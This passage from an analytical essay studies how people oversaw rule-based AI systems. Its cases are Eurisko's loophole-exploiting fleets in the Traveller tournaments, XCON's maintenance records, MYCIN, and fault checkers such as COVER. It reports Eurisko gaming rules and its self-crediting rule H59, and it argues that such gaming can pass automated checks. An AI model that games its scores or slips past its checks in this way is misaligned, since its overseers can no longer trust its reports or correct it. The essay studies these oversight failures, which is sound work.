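Housman understood the faults fairly well. Within about seven months, Housman had identified most of the tricks in Lenat's fleet, and Housman's proposals are short and specific. None of them addresses the crew-loss rule, so Housman either missed that loophole or left it alone.

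Housman's proposal for unhittable ships shows how a small matter of wording can leave a gap. The lifeboats in the published list of Lenat's fleet weighed 1,000 tons each, whereas Traveller players often use "fighter" for craft of under 100 tons. BE suggested a more general version that would apply to any target. A player who rolled 12 could roll again and add 6, as many times as the 12s kept coming. If a target needed a 16, the attacker would have to roll a 12 and then at least a 10, so the chance of a hit would be

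$$\frac{1}{36}\times\frac{1}{6}=\frac{1}{216}.$$

This chance of a hit is tiny, but it can never reach zero, however many adjustments a designer adds. BE's suggestion therefore makes unhittable ships impossible. The ban on repairs made the known trick worthless but left the ships unhittable, so another rule might have made them useful again.

The reviewers also caught some problems before anyone could exploit them. THS warned that a new rule about damage to large guns could cause disputes because of how it interacted with the statistical method of resolving combat. Housman also wanted to let fast ships make strafing runs on the enemy's reserve, and BE saw that a player might hide a huge warship between two small fighters there. Both reviewers were working from the text, so this is decent evidence that readable rules help prevent such problems.

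But a reviewer would have many combinations of rules to read. If the rulebook contained 100 rules and the organisers changed 15, they would alter 1,380 of the 4,950 possible pairs and 62,930 of the 161,700 possible sets of three. Nearly all of these would be harmless, because the rule for fuel, for example, has nothing to do with most of the others. But the lifeboat trick depended on three rules, so a reviewer who checked every pair could have missed it. A simulator applies all the rules in every battle, so it doesn't require a list of combinations.

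### The second fleet

The 1982 fleet was nearly the opposite of the first. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. They still had no large weapons, although the rule changes had made those much cheaper. Lenat writes that experienced players jeered at both fleets. In the 1982 final, his opponent resigned without firing a shot, this time because of a ship with almost no defence.

The changes had made many of Eurisko's best designs and design rules illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still worked. One was that the right choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. In 1981 this had led to 96 ships out of a permitted 100, and to an agility slightly above the minimum. In 1982 it quickly led to the almost defenceless ship. The organisers had mostly fixed particular loopholes, so what Eurisko had learned about where to look for them was still useful.

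In a companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), Lenat writes that the rule changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated, and gives an example. Housman's strafing proposal may have opened another. Under the proposal, only ships with an agility advantage of two over the enemy fleet could make strafing runs, so if the organisers adopted it, entrants had a new reason to build agile ships.

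Players dispute Lenat's example of a damaged ship that fired on itself and sank so that it would not lower the whole fleet's agility. A player in Pete's discussion objects that the published rules contain nothing about scuttling ships, and Pete suspects that a referee allowed it on the day. But Housman had proposed letting players abandon damaged ships, and BE took a fleet's agility to depend only on the ships still in its lines. Under those two rules, a player could speed up a fleet by abandoning its slowest ship. If the organisers adopted anything similar, they created this loophole themselves while trying to make the tactics more varied.

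A list of the 1982 ships might settle the matter, but nobody seems to have one. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post that reproduces the 1981 fleet, reports a failed search for the 1982 fleet.

### How much of the story holds up

The 1981 win is well supported. The *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society* printed the winning fleet in its tenth issue. According to Designers & Dragons' *The Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society v1 Index*, the magazine existed to support Traveller and was edited by Loren Wiseman, a co-founder of Game Designers' Workshop. Lenat cites Wiseman's report of the results. The confirmation therefore comes from the organisers' side, and they had no obvious reason to flatter Lenat.

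However, according to Munn and colleagues, the magazine called the fleet the "most unique" and did not mention a computer. It therefore confirms what Lenat entered but not how he designed it. (Two other contributors to the same discussion thought that the magazine had never printed the winning fleets, so players' memories need some caution too.)

The published list also differs from Lenat's description in places. He mentions one lifeboat and calls it purely defensive, but the list has seven, each with a missile weapon. The main type of ship has a crew of 131, and no type is listed with a crew of 101, although one type's crew figure is missing. A crew of 131 would also fall to 100 after one hit, so the main ships may have used the same trick with more crew than it needed. Lenat doesn't date the 101-person crews, and they could equally have belonged to the 1982 fleet.

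His claim to have become the top-ranked player in the United States needs qualifying. *Note to Self* lists three national tournaments in 1981, in California, New Jersey and Wisconsin, with three different winners and no play-off.

Some players also doubt that the program deserves much credit. Lenat, who claimed 60% of the credit for himself, wrote that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest. One contributor to a later page of *Eurisko and TCS* argues that a simple battle simulator would have been enough to show which fleets were better. The dispute matters for judging Eurisko, but the organisers would have faced much the same problem from Lenat with a simulator.

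Lenat reports that the runner-up in the 1981 tournament had a similar but less extreme fleet, and nothing suggests that a program like Eurisko designed it. It seems that at least one person came close to Eurisko's design by studying the rules. The people who wrote the rules had missed loopholes that a patient reader could find.

Players also argue about the drop tanks. These were external fuel tanks that ships could jettison, and Lenat's fleet needed them to make the required interstellar jump. One player in Pete's discussion thinks the fleet should never have qualified. Another replies by quoting the 1981 conditions, which required the squadron to be capable of the jump but not to keep its tanks afterwards. Lenat wrote that the organisers would eliminate drop tanks for 1983, along with other changes that would force a complete redesign. Tom R, another player, quotes a later correction to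 the rulebook that bars fleets from relying on drop tanks to meet the jump requirement.

Accounts differ on how the contest ended. In his paper, revised in October 1982, Lenat wrote that he looked forward to the 1983 tournament. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quoted him as saying that the organisers had asked him not to return and would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again. Players in *Eurisko trillion credit squadron tournaments* still debate whether this amounted to a ban. The two accounts are compatible if the organisers made their request after Lenat had finished the paper, but the evidence for the threat is his own statement.

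Lenat also told Johnson that the organisers had announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the tournament, too late for Eurisko to have designed a fleet from scratch. But Housman's draft was in Lenat's files five months earlier, so Lenat probably had a fair idea of what was coming, and the second win may have been less of a feat of adaptation than his account suggests.

If Lenat's account of how the tournaments ended is right, the organisers gave up on repairing the rules fast enough to stop him and asked him to stay away. Another entrant could still have simulated a few thousand battles to look for loopholes.

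## Maintenance records from XCON

XCON, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), is the best-documented case of people repairing a large set of readable rules by hand. The set grew from 250 to 6,200 rules during that work, and about half of the rules changed every year. XCON did not write its own rules or try to raise a score, and its maintainers, unlike the tournament organisers, did not face an opponent who searched the rules for gaps.

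### The configuration task

As John McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981), DEC let customers choose the parts of their computers from a long list, so nearly every system it sold was one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 components. Somebody had to check that the order included everything the machine needed, add whatever was missing, and draw diagrams showing technicians where each part went. DEC had tried several times to write a conventional program for this and failed.

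McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on a rule-based configuration program in December 1978. He called it R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports about 420 components for the VAX-11/780, the first computer the program handled, with around eight relevant properties each. The program kept these facts in a database separate from its rules, which held the constraints on how parts could go together. For example, a large backplane (a board that other boards plug into) could usually replace two small ones, but not the second and third in a box, because those two drew power from different regulators.

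XCON divided the job into subtasks, which McDermott called contexts. Assigning power supplies was one of them. Each context had about eight rules. Each rule first tested which context was active, so the cabling rules did not fire while XCON was assigning power supplies. An average order took about 1,050 rule firings.

### From a bad configuration to a changed rule

McDermott doesn't give the full history of any one fault, but he describes how he made repairs and prints several of the finished rules about power supplies. Those rules probably began as one general rule: if a module of any type is in a cabinet, there is space for its power supply, and a power supply is available, then put the power supply in that space.

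This works for most modules. The unibus adaptor, which connects peripheral devices, also needs a regulator called the H7101. With only the general rule, XCON would produce a diagram with no regulator in it. Under the procedure that DEC set up in 1980, the repair would then have gone roughly like this:

1. The person who checks XCON's diagrams at the assembly plant notices the missing regulator and fills in a problem report.
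2. An engineer confirms that the configuration is wrong and decides whether to blame the rules, the component database or the order as somebody typed it in.
3. A maintainer works out which subtask went wrong, and uses the trace of the run to see which of its rules fired.
4. The maintainer asks a hardware expert what XCON should have done, and how the expert would have known to do it.
5. The maintainer copies the faulty rule and makes the copy more specific. It now applies only to unibus adaptors, requires an available H7101, and installs both parts.

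Another rule adds an H7101 to the order if there isn't one. The original rule is unchanged and still handles the other modules.

McDermott calls this rule splitting. He found the offending rule quite easy to locate because the context was usually obvious, and he writes that harmful side-effects were rare and usually confined to that context. Readable rules in small groups evidently made faults quick to explain and repair when XCON had fewer than 800 rules. But McDermott had written most of those rules himself. The five maintainers DEC hired in 1980 are a better test, because they had to repair someone else's program and some had almost no programming experience. By McDermott's account, they could make appropriate changes after about three months of practice with the language.

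Readable rules helped much less with noticing errors. McDermott pressed the experts for exceptions to each rule, and they typically assured him that he had everything. Then they saw XCON's output, looked at him strangely, and asked how it could have done that. The missing conditions usually seemed obvious once someone explained them. But a rule that lacks a condition looks just like a complete rule, so the experts didn't remember what was missing until they saw a bad configuration.

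### Why reading one rule was not enough

The repaired power-supply rules work only if XCON chooses them over the general rule, which still matches. XCON's first version was written in the rule language OPS4, and from 1980 it used its successor, OPS5. Both languages work by forward chaining, as in the car example, on a shared store of facts called working memory. The interpreter runs one matching rule at a time, and that rule's actions can change which rules match next.

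Picking one rule from several that match is called conflict resolution. OPS had several strategies for this, and XCON relied heavily on one that favoured special cases. If one rule matched all the facts that another matched, plus at least one more, the interpreter chose the first.

By this test, the rule that installs a regulator takes priority over the general rule, because it matches the same facts plus an available regulator. The test can't separate the general rule from the rule that orders a missing regulator. The absence of a regulator is not a fact in working memory, so both rules match exactly the same facts, and anyone can understand them in a few seconds without being able to tell which will fire. McDermott writes that the ordering rule fires when it should, so either another strategy selects it or his free English translation leaves out something that distinguishes the two rules.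 If the general rule fired instead, XCON would install the power supply without its regulator, which is the fault the new rules were meant to fix.

Each context also had a rule that amounted to "if this is the current subtask, leave it". Someone reading only that rule would expect it to end every subtask as soon as it began. It actually fired last, because every other rule in the context was a special case of it. XCON had 84 of these rules in 1980, and McDermott admitted with some embarrassment that one general rule could have replaced them all.

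New rules could cause trouble even when the old ones worked perfectly. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, illustrate this with a textbook problem about a monkey that wants some bananas hanging from a ceiling. Two of the rules, slightly simplified, are:

1. If the goal is to hold an object and the object is on the ceiling, then set a goal to move the ladder under it.
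2. If the goal is to hold an object, the object is on the ceiling and the ladder is under it, then set a goal to get on the ladder.

When the ladder is in the corner, only rule 1 matches. When the ladder is under the bananas, both rules match and OPS5 picks rule 2, the special case. So far the rules behave as one would expect from reading them.

Now suppose that the room also has a ceiling fan, which the monkey can't take down. A programmer adds a third rule:

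3. If the goal is to hold an object and the object is fixed to the ceiling, then mark the goal as failed.

If somebody asks for the fan, the result depends on the ladder, which rule 3 doesn't mention.

| Position of the ladder | Rules that match | Which one fires first |
|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 1 and 3 | Very hard to predict, according to Yen and colleagues |
| Under the fan | 1, 2 and 3 | Rule 2, so the monkey sets about climbing the ladder |

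In the second case, rule 2 matches the goal, the fan and the ladder, while rule 3 matches only the goal and the fan, so OPS5 treats rule 2 as the special case. Yen and colleagues explain that in the first case OPS5 doesn't recognise that being fixed to the ceiling is a special case of being on it, because it compares the form of the rules and not their meaning. A programmer who tested rule 3 with the ladder in the corner might see it work and never find the other problem.

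Reading all three rules together would easily avoid this. In XCON, a maintainer could start with the eight or so rules in the same context. But McDermott considered it "more or less impossible" to work out exactly how many rules could fire straight after a given one, because that would mean tracing the effects of every possible order. He could only say that the average was between about two, the figure from 20 sample orders, and eight, the limit set by the contexts.

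### Reports from the assembly plants

DEC tested XCON formally in October and November 1979. Six experts checked its configurations for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all of them easy to fix. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. The total was about 58 hours, or nearly five hours of checking per mistake. If all six experts sat through every session, the checking took about 29 person-hours per mistake. Finding the mistakes must have taken much longer than fixing them.

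By April 1980, XCON had configured over 300 more orders, and experts had rejected only nine of the configurations, or about 3%. From May to the end of the year, however, the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott attributes these reports fairly evenly to incorrect component data, incorrect rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and confusion by whoever filed the report.

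If each report concerned a different order, each type affected about 8% of orders. On that assumption, XCON's rules were at fault in about 16% of orders, and its rules or data in about 24%. DEC had expected XCON to be configuring at least 90% of orders correctly by this time.

McDermott's explanation is that XCON had met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. That is surely part of it, as a simple calculation shows. About a third of the rules never fired in his 20 sample orders. If a faulty rule matters in only one order in 200, the chance that it comes up at all in a test of 50 orders is

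$$1-\left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{50}\approx 22\%.$$

But inexperience doesn't explain why the error rate was so much lower in the 300 earlier orders, unless those orders were easier. Orders had also become more complex, XCON had spread to all of DEC's assembly plants in the United States, and McDermott's team had rewritten the whole program in OPS5. McDermott doesn't separate these causes. Some of the new faults could have come from the rewrite.

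The figures also include only the faults that somebody noticed. A configuration that worked but used an unnecessary cabinet might never have led to a report.

In July 1980, a plant manager complained about behaviour that DEC had specifically asked for. When an order lacked a necessary part, XCON added it, and this was one of the main reasons for building the program. But the plants assembled whatever they could from an incomplete order while somebody contacted the customer about the rest, so XCON's diagram showed a machine that the plants could not yet build. The problem affected about 20% of orders. The team changed XCON to configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out any parts whose prerequisites were missing. Reading the rules would not have exposed the problem, because they worked as intended.

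### How the rule base grew

McDermott gives the number of rules at several stages, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives a later figure.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | 850 | New capabilities and corrections |
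| 1987 | 6,200 | About seven years of regular use |

The number of rules fell only during the rewrite. McDermott and three colleagues dropped about 100 rules that checked whether a subtask had reached its goal and 50 that fetched component data. They eliminated another 150 by removing redundancy, generalising and simplifying. They also added about 50, half of them to replace ordinary code that had handled two subtasks.

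McDermott was surprised by how much smaller the new version was. He concluded that adding knowledge a piece at a time was unavoidable, but tended to leave a knowledge base that was "convoluted" and harder for a maintainer to understand. Case-by-case repair thus makes the collection of rules harder to follow, even though each rule that a maintainer splits remains readable. Rewriting 750 rules took four person-months, and McDermott expected XCON to need at least one more rewrite. At the same pace, rewriting 6,200 rules would take 33 person-months, which is optimistic because a larger program has more interactions to untangle.

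Most of the rules added in the second half of 1980 gave XCON new capabilities. Of about 350 rules, 50 configured incomplete orders a second time, 100 handled customers' special requirements, and 100 planned where the cabinets would stand in a room. Only about 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. According to McDermott, the first two capabilities required virtually no change to the existing rules. This is good evidence that people could easily extend a readable rule base, at least while it had fewer than a thousand rules.

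### Sixty changed rules a week

By 1987, Soloway and colleagues report, approximately half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or

$$\frac{6200\times 0.5}{52}\approx 60$$

a week. In the second half of 1980, the team had added about 12 a week, although this leaves out any old rules that they edited.

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites a similar estimate from DEC, that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. The paper describes a configurator for telephone equipment at AT&T, where the rate of change for some products was close to DEC's. The AT&T program used a quite different language and stored its knowledge mainly as descriptions of products. So a good deal of the change in XCON probably had nothing to do with faults or rules, because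 DEC kept bringing out new products and XCON had to be updated to cover them.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 3,100 changes corrected faults. If the proportions of late 1980 still applied, two-sevenths of them would be corrections, or about 17 a week. This is a rough guess, because in 1980 XCON was a young program gaining features quickly, and the figures from that year count only new rules.

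Changes for new products also matter for oversight, because any change can introduce a fault. If only one changed rule in a hundred contained a new mistake, the maintainers would have had 31 new faults to find each year even after fixing all the old ones. Rapid change also makes a maintainer's knowledge go out of date. If the changes fell at random, only one rule in eight would survive three years untouched. (They probably didn't fall at random, since the rules for a new product line would change more often than those for an old one.)

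Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance as satisfactory but write that the program was becoming harder to change. DEC's maintainers apparently kept it working by putting more effort into each change. Sceptics about large readable systems would predict roughly this, and XCON is a fairly strong case for them because the difficulty grew despite contexts to limit interactions, a formal reporting system, and trained staff. Without figures for hours per change, we can't tell how steeply the effort increased. We also don't know whether the share of missed faults rose.

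### RIME

DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. In *RIME*, Bachant (1988) describes the language as a programming methodology to help engineers design an expert system, and as groundwork for a tool that could gather knowledge from experts.

Yen and colleagues, drawing on the study by Soloway and colleagues, wrote that a major difficulty in maintaining large rule bases was that programmers did not usually state what each rule was for. XCON's early rules had this problem. The name of a context was a symbol with no description attached. Of the 772 rules in 1980, 480 were directly about configuring computers. The other 292 printed the output, counted things, set up empty records or left contexts. McDermott had sorted the rules by purpose for his paper, but a maintainer had to work out a rule's purpose from its conditions and actions.

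RIME was apparently meant to make these purposes explicit. According to Wright and colleagues, DEC also divided XCON's rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise in part of the product range, partly because the products had become too complicated for one person to keep up with.

CLASP, a system built by Yen and colleagues, was separate from RIME but shows how stating a purpose can help. A CLASP rule only decides when to do something, such as getting hold of an object. The methods for doing it are stored together under the task's name. A programmer who wants the monkey to stop trying to get hold of ceiling fans adds another method there and defines "fixed on" as a kind of "on". CLASP can then work out from the definitions that the new method is the special case.

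The conditions about ladders now belong to a different operation, climbing up, so an irrelevant fact such as the ladder's position can no longer decide whether the monkey tries to grab the fan. This structural change fixes the fault in the earlier example. A programmer can also spot wrong definitions before running the program by checking which entries CLASP has classified as special cases. Yen and colleagues had tested CLASP only on the monkey problem, with 2 rules and 14 methods, but they were already rebuilding part of XCON in it to find out how it coped with something larger.

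There is little evidence on whether RIME helped DEC. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential to make maintenance easier while the new version of XCON was still in progress, and Bachant's work was explicitly preliminary. DEC did persist with these programs. In *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), members of its expert-systems team look back on a decade of building them. Showing that RIME worked would have required comparing the time per change, and preferably the number of faults that reached the plants, before and after the rewrite. DEC doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

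The more ambitious goal, a tool that would let experts maintain XCON's knowledge without programmers, proved difficult. *TAQL* (Yost, 1992) describes several such tools for other tasks. One, SALT, was for design problems such as planning an elevator. An engineer entered a requirement in a form, such as at least 6.5 inches of space for two-speed doors, and SALT turned the entry into rules. Because each entry had a defined role, SALT could check whether the knowledge was complete and consistent.

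But a tool like this could fail if the task varied even slightly. A programmer then had to write part of the system by hand, and that part had no stated role. Yost reports that nobody had managed to build such a tool for XCON's task "despite serious efforts". Stating the purpose of each piece of knowledge was evidently easier for a narrow, stable task than for one that had grown in ways its builders hadn't expected.

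### How typical XCON was

XCON lasted unusually long. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications by telephone survey. Most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

Gill found that so many expert systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because of technical or economic failure. Users didn't accept some systems, companies changed their priorities or couldn't keep the developers, and projects ran into trouble when they moved from development to maintenance.

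Readable rules could not have done much about users' attitudes or companies' priorities, but they could have helped when developers left. If a newcomer could learn a system by reading its rules, a company should have been able to replace the people who wrote them. Gill's findings suggest that this was often difficult, though that may also be because companies struggled to hire anyone who knew the rule language or decided that training someone was not worthwhile.

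DEC could afford to do both. By December 1980, when XCON had only 850 rules, the group responsible for it had 12 people. XCON was therefore maintained under good conditions, and its rules still became harder to change.

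## Tests of people and programs looking for faults in readable rules

XCON's maintainers mostly learned of faults from the assembly plants, after the program had produced a bad configuration. Other groups built tools that helped an expert trace a wrong answer back to the rule that produced it, and programs that searched a set of rules for faults before anyone used the rules. A few researchers planted faults in rule bases and counted how many of the faults people could find.

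### Tracing a wrong answer in MYCIN

MYCIN's explanation commands relied on its backward chaining. When the program asked a doctor for a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion, and so on towards the original goal. HOW listed the rules that had led to a conclusion. In the earlier car example, a mechanic asked about the headlights could type WHY and see the rule that dim headlights mean a weak battery. A second WHY would show the rule that a weak battery gives the starter motor too little power.

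Finding a fault one step at a time like this is slow, and the user has to decide where to look. In the 1970s Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS, a program that guided an expert through the search. If MYCIN had attributed an infection to the wrong organism, TEIRESIAS displayed the rules that had led to this conclusion for the expert to check. If a rule was sound, one of the facts it relied on had to be wrong, so the expert next checked the rules that had produced that fact. If MYCIN had instead failed to identify an organism, TEIRESIAS displayed the rules that could have identified it and the conditions that had not been met. The expert then changed a rule or added one.

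TEIRESIAS also compared new rules with old ones. As Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explain in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, it recorded which conditions MYCIN's existing rules used for each type of conclusion, and proposed extra clauses when a new rule lacked one of those conditions. This would catch a careless omission, but not one that the old rules shared.

TEIRESIAS made it much easier to explain and repair a fault in MYCIN's rules, but only after an expert had recognised a wrong diagnosis. MYCIN's builders found wrong diagnoses by running cases through the program. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, they had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteria in the blood by 1973, and revised the rules whenever a problem appeared.

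### Reasons missing from the rules

William Clancey ran into another difficulty when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he argued that the rules gave conclusions but often left out the reasons for them. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and stains them. The rule did not include this, so a student who typed WHY could get the rule but no explanation of it.

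An editor also needs to know the reason for the rule to decide whether the ban should cover a new drug from the same family, and whether it should be lifted if a child might die without the drug. A doctor could answer both questions by considering the drug's effect on teeth, but nobody could answer them from the rule alone.

Clancey's other well-known example is a rule that checked a patient's age before checking for alcoholism, mainly to stop MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. This worked because MYCIN tested the conditions in order and because children are rarely alcoholics, a fact not included in the rule. If an editor had moved the age condition to the end, the rule's logic would have stayed the same, but MYCIN would have asked absurd questions.

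MYCIN's builders attached written justifications to some rules. These could help a human editor, but the inference engine didn't use them, so nothing would have stopped an edit that contradicted a rule's justification.

### Four anomalies in four rules

ONCOCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating patients in cancer trials. In 1982, while its rules were still being written, Suwa and colleagues published a program for checking them. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, describes it as what most people believe was the first such tool. It looked for four kinds of anomaly, and a made-up set of four rules for a garage contains all of them:

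1. If the headlights are dim and the battery is old, then replace the battery.
2. If the battery is old and the headlights are dim, then replace the battery.
3. If the headlights are dim, then replace the battery.
4. If the headlights are dim and the battery is new, then recharge the battery.

The checker lists every combination of conditions and works out which rules apply to each.

| Headlights | Battery | Rules that apply | Conclusion |
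|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | Old | 1, 2 and 3 | Replace |
| Dim | New | 3 and 4 | Replace and recharge |
| Bright | Old | None | None |
| Bright | New | None | None |

Rules 1 and 2 are redundant, because they apply in the same situation and reach the same conclusion. Rule 3 reaches that conclusion with fewer conditions, so it subsumes them both. Rules 3 and 4 conflict when the headlights are dim and the battery is new, since a mechanic should not do both jobs. When the headlights are bright, no rule applies, so the checker reports two missing rules.

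Not all of these are faults. If the inference engine prefers special cases, as OPS5 does, rule 4 overrides rule 3. A car with bright headlights and a new battery needs no work, although an old battery might be worth testing. Redundancy often does no harm until somebody edits rule 1 and forgets to change rule 2.

In MYCIN, however, a duplicate could change the answer. MYCIN gave each conclusion a number for the strength of the evidence, and combined two supporting pieces of evidence, *x* and *y*, as

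$$x + y(1-x).$$

If somebody entered a rule of strength 0.6 twice, MYCIN would count the same evidence as 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84.

Suwa and colleagues give an example from ONCOCIN in which a builder has just added one rule and deleted another. The rules set the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. They use three conditions with two values each, so the table of possible cases has eight rows. Although the rules are few and readable, the table shows one redundant pair, one conflict, and two rows with no rule.

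They don't report how many anomalies the checker found overall, but they write that it suggested rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. They also write that the conflicts and redundancies usually came from a rule assigned to the wrong drug or treatment. Once, the checker proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense. The team discussed why and realised that several yes/no items would be better as alternative values of a single item. This repair made such combinations impossible, because a single item can't have two of its values at once.

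The doctors and programmers found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. A gap between rules is hard to see in a list because each rule can be clear on its own.

### Errors in finished systems

Lockheed's CHECK, described in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987), added tests for loops and for rules whose conclusions were never used. Nguyen and colleagues write that they had analysed a wide variety of knowledge bases with it, but *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) points out that the CHECK papers include no examples from real knowledge bases. CHECK also compared rules in pairs, so it missed redundancies and conflicts that arose across a chain of rules.

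A later checker, COVER, could follow such chains. *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), by Preece and Shinghal, describes running it on five systems that their developers had tested, considered finished and delivered. COVER still found errors, which the developers then corrected. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* gives the number of anomalies in four of the systems. The last column shows anomalies per 100 rules, calculated from each total and the system's size.

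| System | Purpose | Rules or equivalent | Redundancy | Conflict | Loops | Missing rules | Per 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | Fault diagnosis for NASA | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| TAPES | Recommending adhesive tape | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 10.9 |
| DISPLAN | Planning health care | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 | 16.3 |
| DMS1 | Fault diagnosis for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

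These counts seem to leave out some harmless reports. They include no missing rules for DMS1, for example, although Preece and Shinghal describe a false alarm of this type in that system. COVER had reported that no rule covered a case in which someone had replaced a fuse that had not blown.

The largest system had the fewest anomalies for its size. Because the four systems also differed in many other ways, this is only mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to oversee large rule bases. Preece and Shinghal suspect that long chains of rules and rules containing variables led to more mistakes, and DISPLAN was the only system that used variables extensively.

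One of the NASA errors was a single wrong word. A rule for diagnosing a failure in a thruster unit required one control to be off while a gyroscope was on, when it should have required the control to be on. The combination in the rule was impossible, so the rule could never fire. A rule that never fires produces no strange output for anyone to notice. COVER caught the error because someone had specified that the combination was impossible.

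An error in DISPLAN came from two rules that both look sensible:

- If the patient is homeless, then the answer to "going home" is no.
- If the patient is homeless, then every item in the home assessment is irrelevant.

"Going home" was itself an item in the home assessment, so the program could give it both the values "no" and "irrelevant", though it allowed only one. To notice the conflict, a reader would have had to remember what was on the list of assessment items, which neither rule mentions.

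COVER's results are good evidence that writing rules in a formal language can help people notice faults, provided that a program checks them. COVER found faults in rules that the developers had already read and had usually tested on many cases. But the faults it found most easily and reliably were simple ones, such as conditions that nothing could satisfy.

### The limits of checking

A complete search for missing rules can become enormous. Twenty yes/no conditions have

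$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

combinations. At a minute each, a person would need nearly nine working years to consider them all. With 30 conditions, it would take about 9,000.

ONCOCIN's builders avoided the problem by dividing the rules into small groups by drug and treatment, each with its own table. This doesn't always work. Preece and colleagues had two knowledge bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules set the value of the same item and would have gone into the same table.

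Comparing rules in pairs takes less work. A rule base of XCON's eventual size has about 19 million pairs, which a computer can compare easily. A person who spent ten seconds on each pair would need about 27 working years.

Following chains of rules takes more computation. KB-Reducer, a checker from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, worked out which combinations of facts would lead to each conclusion. A fact could be true, false or absent, so in the worst case *n* facts gave 3ⁿ combinations, or about 3.5 billion for 20 facts. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* reports that in practice the program needed only about 35,000 combinations for a base of 570 rules, and took ten hours of computer time. Boeing later used a version of it on seven systems and never met the worst case, although its developers still found that it took a great deal of computation to run.

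COVER saved time by considering only facts that the existing rules already mentioned together. It could therefore miss the same connections as the people who wrote the rules. If nobody had realised that a patient's housing affected a treatment, COVER would not have looked for a rule that connected them.

Some questions about rules are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs. One is whether a given rule in a language such as OPS5 will ever fire. Rules in these languages can keep creating new facts, which lets them imitate any other computer program. If a checker could always tell whether a rule would fire, a programmer could write rules that imitate some program step by step, add the rule "if the program has finished, then print *done*", and use the checker to find out whether the program would ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936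 that no method can answer this question for every program, so no such checker can exist.

A checker can still give correct answers about many rule bases, including every one with a fixed, finite list of possible facts. But for some programs it must return "don't know" or run forever. Preece also notes that ordinary anomaly checks work less well on OPS5-style systems, because their behavior depends so much on the order in which the rules fire. XCON was an OPS5 program, so it would have been hard to check.

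The alternative is to prove that a program meets its requirements. Most of the early attempts that Preece describes took great effort even though they used toy problems such as noughts and crosses. They also needed a precise statement of what the program was supposed to do, which people often found difficult to write.

### A self-crediting rule passes the checks

A checker without a statement of purpose would probably have approved H59, the Eurisko rule that claimed credit for other rules' discoveries. The rule amounted to "if a new conjecture has high worth, then add this rule's name to its discoverers".

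H59 doesn't conflict with other rules, because a conjecture can have several discoverers. It isn't redundant, and no other rule subsumes it, because no other rule adds this name to the list of discoverers. It also leaves no gaps, because it applies to every conjecture with high worth. If some of those conjectures previously had no discoverer, H59 would count as an improvement in a check for missing rules.

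A checker could catch some other kinds of gaming. EVA, a later Lockheed tool, tested whether a rule was redundant by removing it, assuming its conditions, and trying to prove its conclusion from the rest of the knowledge base. This test would catch the rule from the start of the car example's search for high scores, "if the car has a battery, then the battery is either weak or not weak", because its conclusion is always true. It would miss the other gamed rule, "if the car is in the garage, then something is wrong with it", because nothing else in the knowledge base implies it. A redundancy check would therefore push the search away from empty rules and towards exploits with a little more content.

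People could also give a checker information about the purpose of a score. EVA and COVER both accepted lists of impossible combinations, such as a patient who is male and pregnant. Lenat could have declared that a rule must not be listed as the discoverer of a conjecture it had not helped make. A checker with a record of which rules had contributed to each conjecture could then have flagged H59 and any later rule that did the same thing.

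That would have been a benefit of storing knowledge explicitly. But Lenat would have needed to think of the constraint before the search found the exploit, or at least to write down exactly what the discoverer's slot was for. Eurisko's rules also contained pieces of Lisp code, and Turing's result implies that no general procedure can determine what arbitrary code will do.

### Experiments with planted faults

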